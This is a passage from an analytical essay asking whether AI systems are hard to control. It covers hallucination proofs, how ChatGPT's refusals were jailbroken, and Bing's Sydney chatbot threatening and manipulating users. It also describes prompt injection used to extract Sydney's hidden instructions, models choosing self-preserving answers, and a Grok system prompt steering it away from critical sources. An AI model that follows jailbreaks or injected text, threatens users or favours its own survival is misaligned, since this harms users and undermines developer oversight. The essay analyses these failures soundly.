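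A weaker version of Marcus's claim still holds. The models' information about their own ignorance is patchy and carries over poorly to new kinds of question. In the Karpathy case, it tracked his fame when it should have tracked the model's knowledge of his papers. A few linked facts about states and capitals are also much less than a full world model. Some false answers do come from inability. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives words in chunks of several letters, which don't directly show the spelling. The error was fixed in DeepSeek-R1, a more capable reasoning model from the same company, which spells out the word before counting.

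Other researchers have argued that no model of any kind could stop hallucinating. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computer program that gives one answer to each possible question. They define truth as a function that specifies the single correct answer to every question, and they define hallucination as any departure from it. The proof uses an old method called diagonalisation:

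1. List all the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List all possible questions in the same way.
3. Choose a truth in which the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on down the list.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question n is instead chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any single computable model and conclude that hallucination is inevitable in real models too.

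The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Each question has exactly one correct answer, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. If it were always acceptable, a one-line program that printed it every time would be a counterexample to the theorem. Kalai and colleagues make essentially this reply with their example of a question list and calculator. The proof also constructs its correct answers to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that facts about birthdays or chemistry are determined that way.

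Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They strengthen the theorem by showing that a single set of correct answers can make every possible model fail, but argue that this has no practical importance because a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that hardly anyone asks. Suppose half of the questions users ask have length 1, a quarter have length 2, an eighth have length 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 fails on infinitely many, but only about one in a million of the questions it is asked will be that long. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. So when real models hallucinate often, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

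Suzuki and colleagues' requirement of enough data is demanding. There is not enough data about facts that appear once or never in the training text, and Kalai and colleagues' estimate is about exactly those facts. The two results do not conflict, because Suzuki and colleagues explicitly set aside cases where the training data falls short of the real world. But their reply is little help to someone asking about an obscure person's birthday, unless the model can abstain.

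*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the impossibility proof that models cannot fully correct themselves and need outside help, such as a search tool or human review. The advice is sensible, but the theorem is a poor reason for it. A language model joined to a search engine is still a computer program, so the theorem applies to it too, unless the search engine has the answer to everything. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a search can find nothing and a test graded only right or wrong will still reward an answer.

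The proofs would do little to support the argument about control even if they described real models well. An error that no possible program could avoid is purely a case of inability, since no developer could have steered the model away from it. People who cite hallucination as evidence that AI is hard to control need to rely on errors that could have been avoided.

### A test that separates the two

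Not knowing a fact is a capability deficit. Stating a made-up one is a control failure if the model had usable information that it did not know and its developer had tried to make it abstain in such cases. Most discussions of hallucination rates, which have generally fallen over time, count only wrong answers and so mix the two together. An experiment to separate them would need three measurements on the same set of questions:

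1. How often does the model get each question right over many attempts, when guessing costs nothing? This shows which answers it knows.
2. Do its own estimates, the agreement between its answers or its internal features separate the questions it knows from those it does not?
3. When the question states a penalty for errors, and the researchers vary the penalty, does the model abstain where its own estimates say it should?

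If the second measurement shows no difference between known and unknown questions, the false answers come from inability, and the model needs better knowledge or better self-knowledge. If there is a difference and the model abstains once the penalty is stated, it could have done better all along, and an instruction was enough to steer it. The troubling result would be a model that estimates its chance of being right at 30%, is told that each error loses three points, and still answers after its developer has trained it not to.

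In the second measurement, a researcher who compares ten answers may learn something that the model cannot use while writing a single answer. By the Codex paper's standard, a model still counts as capable if it needs a little further training to use that information. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict success would meet this standard on familiar kinds of question, but it is less clear that they would on new ones.

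Kalai and colleagues propose something close to the third measurement in the *Nature* version of their paper. They call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric", and say that a model that does well across different penalties shows "controllable abstention". They report that GPT-5-mini has slightly lower ordinary accuracy than o4-mini but overtakes it when the questions include the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini probably guesses more when it is told that wrong answers carry no penalty. If so, its abstention responds to instructions, which is evidence that OpenAI can control this behaviour fairly well in that model.

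The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave look more like a failure of control, though the evidence is much thinner. Its answer changed on each of three attempts, which suggests it had no strong preference for any of the dates, but it answered every time despite being told to respond only if it knew. Three replies to one question cannot show how hard DeepSeek had tried to prevent such guessing.

The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy is harder to classify as an inability or a failure of control. Anthropic had trained the model to avoid inventing answers, and the training worked for questions about Batkin and Batson. It failed when a famous name activated the wrong features, so the model may not have had accurate information about its own ignorance. A little more training on obscure questions about famous people could settle which it was. If the model still could not tell when it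 didn't know the answer, the problem was an inability. If it learned to abstain, the capability had been within reach from the start, and Anthropic could steer the model once it knew what to correct.

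## ChatGPT's guardrails and the users who got past them

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful and offensive requests. Within days of its release on 30 November 2022, users had found ways to make it answer them. OpenAI had worked hard to prevent these answers, whereas Meta had barely tried to stop Galactica from inventing science. In December the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued more generally, in *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing...*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the leading AI companies cannot control the systems they build.

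### What Alexander and Marcus made of the failures

Alexander wrote that it did not matter whether his readers cared about a chatbot making racist remarks, because OpenAI cared, and very clever people there had applied the best methods they knew. ChatGPT still explained how to commit crimes if users phrased the request oddly enough. Nobody at OpenAI had programmed it to teach car theft, though Alexander recalled people saying ten years earlier that AI needs no alignment because it only does what its programmers tell it to. When he asked, people in the field freely admitted that they had no better method ready for much smarter systems. Leike and Sutskever admitted the same in a 2023 statement for OpenAI, which MIRI quotes.

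Alexander's figures came from a smaller experiment. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. According to Alexander, its staff had to find and penalise 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate at which they occurred, and skilled users could still get round the training. He guessed that every further 6,000 examples would halve the rate again, in which case 60,000 would cut it about a thousandfold, but not to zero.

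Alexander also doubted that more of the same training would fix the problem. The people who rate answers want them to be helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims sometimes conflict. Penalising unhelpful answers can make a model invent things, and penalising inventions can make it say something offensive. His larger fear was that a smarter AI would behave well while its developers were watching and misbehave later. He thought ChatGPT was far too limited to do this, so its failures are not evidence for that fear.

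Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT so that the public would find its faults for free. If he was right, the case is weaker, because users in December 2022 were getting past unfinished guardrails. The failures that remained after OpenAI had used the public's findings would then be better evidence that AI systems are hard to control.

Two months later, Marcus assessed ChatGPT's guardrails in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, an essay republished by Communications of the ACM, which dates one of its examples to February 2023. He credited the guardrails with making ChatGPT better behaved than Galactica and noted that it often refused simple requests for antisemitic content, but he called the guardrails "only skin deep". Shawn Oakley, a software engineer, easily got ChatGPT to write conspiracy theories about politicians, as well as medical misinformation backed by invented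 studies. Marcus expected OpenAI to patch the failures he published and users to find new ones.

Marcus and Alexander both compared ChatGPT to an alien, but they explained its behaviour differently. Marcus thought it matched a user's words against its training text and had no understanding of right and wrong, so nobody could align it with a finite amount of data. Alexander was struck that ChatGPT could explain its rules and still break them. When asked to play a well-known AI safety advocate, it explained why answering would be wrong and then answered. ChatGPT usually refused harmful requests when they were made plainly, which is better evidence that it could apply its rules than its reciting them in character. Its developer had trained it to refuse and it was able to, so the cases where users got past its guardrails were control failures.

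### Why refusal training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims conflict. A user can write a harmful request that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless instruction or by producing text that the base model would treat as very improbable.

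The conflict exists even within RLHF. Wei and colleagues point to the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT, an earlier model, which they say GPT-4's training built on. In simplified form, it trains the model to maximise

reward − a × (departure from the base model) + b × (success at predicting ordinary text)

where a and b set the weight of each aim. The reward stands for what human raters prefer, including refusals. The other two terms keep the model close to what it learned from text, so the developer never trains for good behaviour alone. This shows that there is a trade-off, but not that refusal has to lose. A large enough penalty for harmful answers could outweigh the other terms, at least for the kinds of request that the training included.

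The other reason is that refusal training covers fewer kinds of requests than the model can handle. A base model learns from an enormous variety of text, while the examples used to teach it to refuse are far fewer and more alike. The model can therefore follow a request written in a form unlike any of those examples, and it responds as if it had no safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They added 317 requests written by GPT-4, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude had refused. Attacks based on the two ideas worked on all 32 of the companies' requests and on more than 96% of the full set, even though the companies had already updated their models against earlier jailbreaks.

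OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. This figure is compatible with the results of the attacks because it does not cover users who search for a request that will work. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its accuracy, although they say the answers often seemed accurate. Their figures therefore measure how often the models failed to refuse, and are weaker evidence of how much harm the answers could have done.

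Two more results support the explanation. When the researchers kept the layout of one attack but reversed its instructions, GPT-4 stopped giving forbidden answers to any request in the set. This shows that the attack had worked because of its instructions, not merely because it looked strange. The researchers also wrote requests in an unusual form that GPT-4 could read but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not. GPT-4 gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the requests and unclear answers to 91%.

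So the weaker model's lack of ability had protected it, which suggests that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself. Developers have to teach a model to use each new ability safely. A filter also cannot block a disguised request that it cannot read. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

These findings support Marcus's description of the guardrails better than his description of the model. GPT-4 could follow instructions in forms that look nothing like ordinary writing, which is hard to explain as surface word matching, but its refusals carried over to those forms much less well.

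Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' models or training data, and they say they confirmed their hypotheses only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for the failures were not sufficiently understood.

### Whether the weakness is built in

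Millière traces the weakness to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a prompt. A language model can translate a new English sentence into French after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its internal numbers. Before large language models, developers had to train a separate program for each task, such as translation or summarizing. Since a user can set up a forbidden task in the same way as a translation, Millière concludes that developers cannot remove the weakness without severely damaging the model's abilities.

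That claim is about how much a fix would reduce a model's ability to learn, and the link between the two abilities does not settle it. Learning from instructions does not require obeying everyone who gives them. A bank clerk can learn a new procedure from a memo and still ignore a memo from a stranger. But the clerk can usually tell who sent a memo, whereas a language model receives its developer's instructions and its user's message as the same kind of text. Developers might be able to teach models to distinguish the two without making them less able to learn, and if they can, Millière's argument is much weaker.

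Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that a weakness of this kind is unavoidable. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the share of the bad source before anyone types anything. Post-training makes α small. But a prompt changes the shares, because text that is typical of the bad source is evidence that the bad source is at work. After a prompt s, the odds of bad behaviour against good are

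α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α, the initial probability of the bad source, is one in a million, and each hostile sentence in the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. After six such sentences, the two sources are about equally likely. After nine, the bad source is about a thousand times as likely as the good one, and the model behaves badly 99.9% of the time. If the developer makes the bad source a million times rarer, the attacker needs only six more sentences. In general, the length of prompt that guarantees bad behaviour grows with log(1/α)/β, where β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad source.

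Other defences also lengthen the attack without preventing it. A system prompt adds to the required length roughly in proportion to its own. Generating a thousand answers and choosing the best-behaved one would add just three sentences to the attack in the example above. An attacker has to write more in total in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's refusals become part of the text and work against the attack.

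The researchers tried this on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They could not extract a bad source from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama to express the unwanted behaviour and used it to write the hostile prompts. About three sentences were enough to change the original model's behaviour. The estimate of β was also five times larger for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

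The theorem follows from its assumptions. The assumption that gets the most attention, that α is above zero, is probably the safest, because no developer can show that a behaviour has zero chance of occurring. It is harder to accept that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and that each additional hostile sentence adds further evidence for it. If a developer trains a model on many hostile conversations that end in a refusal, the good source produces hostile conversations too, so hostile text becomes weak evidence of the bad source. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the required prompt length could grow differently if β shrank as the prompt got longer. They leave open whether real models divide into sources like these.

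The proof also concerns only the next sentence the model writes. The experiments used disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, and getting a model to produce one of those doesn't show that it would give working instructions for a weapon. Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed model and a prompt as long as the attacker needs. A company can limit prompt length, block suspicious prompts or close the account of someone who keeps trying. Wolf and colleagues accept that length limits could work in theory, because a smaller α requires a longer prompt.

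Their result makes it doubtful that a developer can secure a model just by making bad behaviour rare. It has more to do with control than the hallucination proofs do, because a model that writes a forbidden answer could have refused, while the proofs concern questions that a model cannot answer correctly.

### Whom a jailbroken model obeys

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that jailbreaks don't show that AI is uncontrollable. They say a jailbroken model is obeying its user, so a user who finds a prompt that produces the forbidden answer they wanted has successfully controlled the model.

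This seems right as a description of most jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish jailbreaks, which bring out something the model does well, from older attacks on neural networks, which tried to cause errors such as mislabelling a picture. A jailbroken model serves the user's purpose, so jailbreaks are poor evidence that models have harmful aims of their own. People who cite them as early signs of a rebellious AI are claiming too much.

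Belrose and Pope's reply does not solve the developer's problem. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse certain users but could not make it do so reliably. A company that cannot set lasting limits on what its product does for users lacks an important kind of control, even if every user is satisfied. The reply is also weaker for agents, which read files and web pages that neither the developer nor the user wrote. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.5 often followed stray instructions. Finally, the reply does not explain hostility that users did not ask for, which some people reported from Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in 2023.

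Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) against looking for safety inside the model, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on its context. A persuasive email may be ordinary marketing or part of a fraud, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish the two. An email provider or a bank may be better placed to stop the fraud, because it can see the suspicious link or the payment.

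This argument is persuasive for fraud and misinformation, including much of what worried Marcus. Accepting it would also have spared OpenAI some embarrassment, since an offensive remark that a journalist has worked to obtain does little harm. The argument is weaker when the text itself supplies the dangerous part, as detailed instructions for making a pathogen might. Outside defences could still help, such as checks on orders by laboratories that sell DNA, but refusing the request would stop the attempt earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not say how to control an agent that causes harm by its own actions before anyone outside can intervene. And if they are right that training alone cannot make a model safe, they have conceded much of what Alexander claimed.

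### How much work a jailbreak takes

Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its immediate problem. He thought that within months or years chatbots might approach the usual standard of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives" can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system they had tested. But the effort required had risen steeply. For requests related to biological weapons, the experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

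That roughly fortyfold increase counts against the view that developers can only patch one example at a time. It also fits Alexander's forecast fairly well, although seven hours is closer to the effort of an obsessive user than to that of Mossad. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of harm, so it cannot establish a general rate of improvement. Developers also now surround their models with filters and monitoring, so the extra hours measure how well the whole system resists attack. Some of the gain probably came without making the model itself easier to steer.

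*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that work on resisting jailbreaks risks "treading water". In earlier work on attacks against image-recognition programs, researchers repeatedly announced defences that better tests then showed did not work. Judging whether a language model has given a harmful answer is harder than judging whether a program has mislabelled a picture, so a weak defence may look strong for longer.

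The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak can also make a model seem better protected than it is. One person may spend seven hours finding a method that others can copy in a minute, until the developer notices and blocks it. Alexander's own reservation was that finding failures and training them away no longer works once a single failure would be disastrous. A seven-hour search will discourage nearly everyone who wants an offensive joke, but it is a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on a biological weapon, which is the kind of user these safeguards most need to stop.

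## Microsoft's Sydney: hostile behaviour and its disputed cause

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that insulted and threatened users who had not asked it to. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, generally had to find a way around its guardrails to get bad behaviour. Microsoft obviously did not want the hostility, and the chatbot was usually polite, so this looks like a control failure. How much it adds to the argument that AI systems are hard to control depends on how hard Microsoft had tried to prevent it, and for months outsiders could only guess.

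### The launch and the five-turn limit

According to *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. The search engine now included a chatbot that could find web pages and use them in its answers. At first, only people from a waiting list could try it. Within three days, some of them had published what they took to be its hidden instructions. They had used prompt injection, in which text from a user or a web page overrides the developer's instructions. The chatbot became widely known as Sydney, Microsoft's codename for it.

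A week after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported complaints of "unhinged" messages. Some testers were hackers trying to extract the chatbot's secrets, but others only wanted film times or the date. In one exchange that Mowshowitz describes in *AI #1*, the chatbot called an article about prompt injection a hoax and the person who devised the attack its enemy, then called the user an enemy too for asking about it. In another, it repeatedly told a user that he was a rude liar and not a real person, though Mowshowitz notes that this user did seem to have been lying.

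The most famous conversation appeared in The New York Times on 16 February. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) recounts how the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Roose had prompted some of the strange replies by asking, as a hypothetical exercise, for the darkest fantasies of its "shadow self", but he had not prompted the declaration of love.

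Microsoft blamed long conversations. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI there, wrote that they could confuse the model and lead to a tone the company had not intended. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that the model was losing track of who had said what. After several rude messages, it would predict what the user might say next instead of replying, and during an argument the most likely prediction was another argumentative message.

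Microsoft therefore limited each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The company also made the chatbot decline questions about Sydney or its feelings. Parakhin said most conversations lasted only one to three turns anyway. Most testers, then, probably never saw the hostility, though nobody published figures on how often it occurred.

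Parakhin's account explains fairly well how a quarrel got worse, but not why the chatbot sometimes started one or why ChatGPT hardly ever did. For example, a tester reported that the chatbot replied with suspicion to a harmless question about ASCII art.

### Complaints from India

Microsoft had a chance to learn of the problem earlier. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that it had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what testers saw in February. Marcus found another post, dated 5 December, with similar gaslighting and emoticons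 (*What did they know, and when did they know it?*).

Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without a complaint of this type. Perhaps the complaints never reached his team. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who drew attention to Gupta's post, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may be right, but Gupta had found the behaviour outside the lab more than two months before the launch.

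In 2023 Microsoft said that the Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models". If an older, weaker model wrote the replies Gupta received, the size of the new model cannot be the whole explanation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times story, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 test included an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft ran it without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Microsoft denied this at the time. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft later confirmed the use of GPT-4, after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. So Gupta may well have been using much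 the same model as the February testers, and the Indian complaints do not show that an older model behaved the same way.

### Why Bing behaved worse than ChatGPT

In an online post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger collected screenshots of the hostile replies. He chose cases in which the chatbot did something its developers presumably did not want, and he thought them clearly worse than ChatGPT's jailbreaks. He was mainly surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the post-training. But he also raised a possibility he called "the scary hypothesis", that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT and that failures resembling the pursuit of a goal are harder to remove from larger models.

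As partial evidence, he cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Ethan Perez and others, including Hubinger, released in December 2022. They used a language model to write large sets of test questions and gave these to Anthropic's models of various sizes, with varying amounts of RLHF. On questions about self-preservation, smaller models without RLHF gave the self-preserving answer about half the time, the rate expected by chance. The largest gave it about 60% of the time, and models with more RLHF expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

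These results fit Sydney's behaviour only loosely. Choosing an answer that favours survival is very different from threatening a user. The study also found that larger models tend to agree with the user's stated views, whereas Sydney was notorious for arguing. Most importantly, Perez and colleagues did not compare how hard it is to train a given behaviour out of small and large models, which is what the scary hypothesis is about.

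The threats also probably didn't reflect any goal. A language model can write a villain's lines without planning anything, much as it can describe a paper that doesn't exist, which is a good reason not to treat the threats as evidence of hidden plans. They were still unacceptable to Microsoft, and a lack of goals would be less reassuring in a system that turned the model's text into actions.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, attributed the difference to training. He guessed that Microsoft had received an early version of GPT-4 and trained it on sample conversations, with little or no RLHF. OpenAI had spent years collecting human feedback and had little reason to share it. Microsoft was hurrying to launch before Google and had only about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Training on sample conversations is much quicker than RLHF because the developer only has to continue ordinary text prediction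 on new texts.

A model trained this way imitates good conversations but is never penalised for bad ones. It does well as long as the conversation resembles the samples. Once it writes one strange reply, that reply becomes part of the text it has to continue, so the next is likely to be stranger. ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner, which Gwern attributed to RLHF. If he was right, the five-turn limit kept errors from accumulating but did not remove the underlying tendency. Web search could make the problem worse, since a user who asked about Sydney could cause Bing to retrieve reports of its outbursts and add them to the prompt.

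Microsoft's description of its own work partly supported Gwern's view. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible AI engineering, said at the launch that Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model through fine-tuning. She also described a simulator in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations, so that Microsoft could find harmful replies and test remedies. Her example was a request for help planning an attack on a school. Microsoft had done much more than Meta did with Galactica, but its work concentrated on dangerous requests from users, and Bird did not mention RLHF.

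Her silence is weak evidence, because the fine-tuning could have included RLHF. Gwern also pointed to Sydney's repetitive phrasing, which is common in base models. But an early version of Google's LaMDA had no RLHF and apparently did not repeat itself like this. Poor sample conversations may have been as much a cause as missing RLHF.

Narayanan listed four possibilities, which Marcus, in *Why is Bing so reckless?*, restates:

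- Microsoft had released a new model, perhaps GPT-4, without guardrails.
- It had left out a filter because the filter would have made a search engine too annoying to use.
- It had switched the filter off for the limited release, to learn what could go wrong.
- It had expected written instructions to be enough and had not foreseen how they would fail.

In all of these explanations, the cause is a decision by Microsoft, but Marcus also suggested that the technology could be at fault. Perhaps Microsoft had applied the RLHF that worked for ChatGPT to the new model, and the RLHF failed there. He compared this to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games extremely well but broke down in Breakout if someone moved the paddle up by a few pixels. If safety training is that fragile, he argued, every update to a language model might need completely new training, and nobody could assume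 that the next version was safe.

RLHF is a training method, not a component that a company can move from one model to another. But Microsoft could have reused the reward model, or the human ratings behind it, and either might have suited the new model badly. Even then, the lesson would be less alarming than Marcus suggested. Repeating post-training for each new model is expensive, but it can still produce a model that behaves well.

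### What came out later

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. Hubinger and Gwern had both been right to suspect that Bing used a more powerful model than ChatGPT did.

The best evidence about training came in June, when The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft had launched despite a warning from OpenAI against rushing. OpenAI had said that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises the story.

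Gwern regards his guess as confirmed. He is roughly right, but the report relied on anonymous sources and supports "too little training" better than "no RLHF". At the start of March, Parakhin had said that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. Microsoft evidently had models with RLHF by then, but Parakhin did not say what it had been using three weeks earlier.

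Each of Narayanan's possibilities has a little support, and they are compatible with one another. Parakhin called the hostile conversations a genuine surprise, and complained that a model restrained enough to avoid inventing things became "super-boring". Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired that some problems could be solved only once real people were using the chatbot. Nadella had an obvious reason to describe an embarrassing launch as a planned experiment. No public evidence supports Marcus's explanation, and OpenAI's reported warning counts against it, because the warning was about training that the model had not yet had.

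The most useful comparison is with GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI said it spent about six months improving with human feedback before release. Users could still jailbreak the released version, but it did not become known for threatening people or declaring its love for them. If hostility were hard to remove from larger models, GPT-4 should have had the problem too. The comparison is imperfect, because Bing added web search and its own instructions, but it is fairly strong evidence that more of the standard training would have prevented most of Sydney's misbehaviour.

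Articles and transcripts about Sydney entered the text used to train later models, which Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, counts among the permanent effects of the affair. People have since reported Sydney-like outbursts from other companies' models. Some of these outbursts may be imitations of Sydney, but such reports cannot show how often that happens.

### How much the cause changes the conclusion

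Suppose someone is undecided about the claim that standard training does not steer models reliably, and gives it a probability of 50%. They then learn that a chatbot has threatened its users. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hostility if the claim is true ÷ chance of hostility if it is false)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and that hostility from a fully trained model is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Seeing hostility then changes the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to 10/11, or 91%. A model with hardly any safety training may well turn hostile whether or not full training works, so suppose the ratio for such a model is only 1.2. The probability then rises only to 1.2/2.2, or 55%, so the same threats would be very weak evidence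 for the claim.

In February 2023 most people did not know how much training the model had received. It is tempting to split the difference between 55% and 91% and settle on 73%, but that is usually wrong, because the hostility is also a clue about the training. The following chances of a hostile chatbot, also invented, have the same ratios as before:

| Training the model received | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
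|---|---|---|
| Full | 2% | 20% |
| Thin | 50% | 60% |

Assuming full and thin training seemed equally likely at first, the overall chance of hostility is 40% if the claim is true and 26% if it is false. The ratio is about 1.5, so seeing hostility raises the probability of the claim to only 61%. Because hostility is much more common after thin training, seeing it also raises the chance of thin training from 50% to 83%.

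This result depends on thin training often producing hostility. If the figures in the bottom row were 5% and 6%, the ratio for thin training would still be 1.2, but someone who didn't know the cause should move to 79%. A chatbot's hostility would then suggest that full training had failed. So in 2023 it would have helped a great deal to know how other thinly trained chatbots behaved, but few people outside the companies knew.

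The later reports make thin training by far the more likely cause. Someone who started at 50% and accepted these invented numbers should therefore have ended up close to 55%. They should have changed their view of Microsoft rather more, because the model's developer had reportedly warned the company and people had complained on its own forum.

### Whether ignorance of the cause is itself evidence

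Holden Karnofsky, a former member of OpenAI's board who writes about risks from AI, thought the uncertainty was the important part. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he asks whether Sydney was an early sign of the dangers he had been writing about, and answers yes and no.

He based the "no" on his best guess at the cause, which was that Bing was acting out a kind of story it had seen before and had probably not developed goals of its own. He also found Gwern's guess plausible, so the problem might be easy to fix. Bing itself did not remotely threaten a global catastrophe.

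Karnofsky's reason for answering "yes" was that nobody had clearly explained the behaviour. Companies were racing to build ever larger systems with very little idea of what went on inside them. If a model was polite or hostile, or good or bad at mathematics, people could only speculate about why. He expected Bing to become less strange over time, but feared that this would falsely reassure people.

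Whether ignorance of the cause counts as evidence depends on who was ignorant. Karnofsky had no access to Bing and worked from tweets and articles, so he did not know how Microsoft had trained the model, although Microsoft did. Much of the public mystery came from ordinary corporate secrecy, which would have been just as strict for a program that its makers understood perfectly. OpenAI had also warned of bizarre responses before the launch, so the trouble was at least partly predictable.

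Even people who know how a model was trained cannot fully explain its behaviour. "Too little RLHF" may explain why nothing suppressed the hostility, but not why this model told a married columnist that it loved him. OpenAI's warning, at least as newspapers reported it, did not predict anything so specific. Parakhin could say that the model lost track of who was speaking, but a confused model might equally have become dull or incoherent. Nobody has published an explanation, based on the model's internal workings, of why its confusion led to threats and declarations of love.

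Developers could not have given such an account of ChatGPT's politeness either. If people understand well-behaved and badly behaved models equally poorly, the bad behaviour draws attention to this poor understanding but adds no new evidence of it. Karnofsky's wording is compatible with this, since he wrote that Bing illustrated the point.

People can also control a system without knowing how it works. They bred reliable working dogs long before they knew anything about genes, and Karnofsky himself considered it straightforward to change an AI's behaviour. Ignorance of the mechanism matters most in untested situations, where a developer who doesn't know why a model behaves well has little reason to expect it to keep doing so. Microsoft had tested its chatbot on thousands of simulated conversations, but Parakhin said the model playing the hostile user was less creative than real people and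 "very nice by default".

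## Grok in July 2025: small changes with wide side effects

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X. xAI published the instructions it blamed, so outsiders can judge how much of the behaviour they explain, whereas Microsoft never fully explained what had gone wrong with Sydney. Earlier that year OpenAI had changed how it trained ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering users. Researchers had also found that training a model to write unsafe computer code could change its answers on other subjects. In each case a narrow change had much wider effects than the people who made it expected.

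### Sixteen hours on X

Grok replies to posts on X, and xAI steers those replies partly through a system prompt. The prompt had already caused trouble in February 2025, when users noticed that it contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and the company removed the line.

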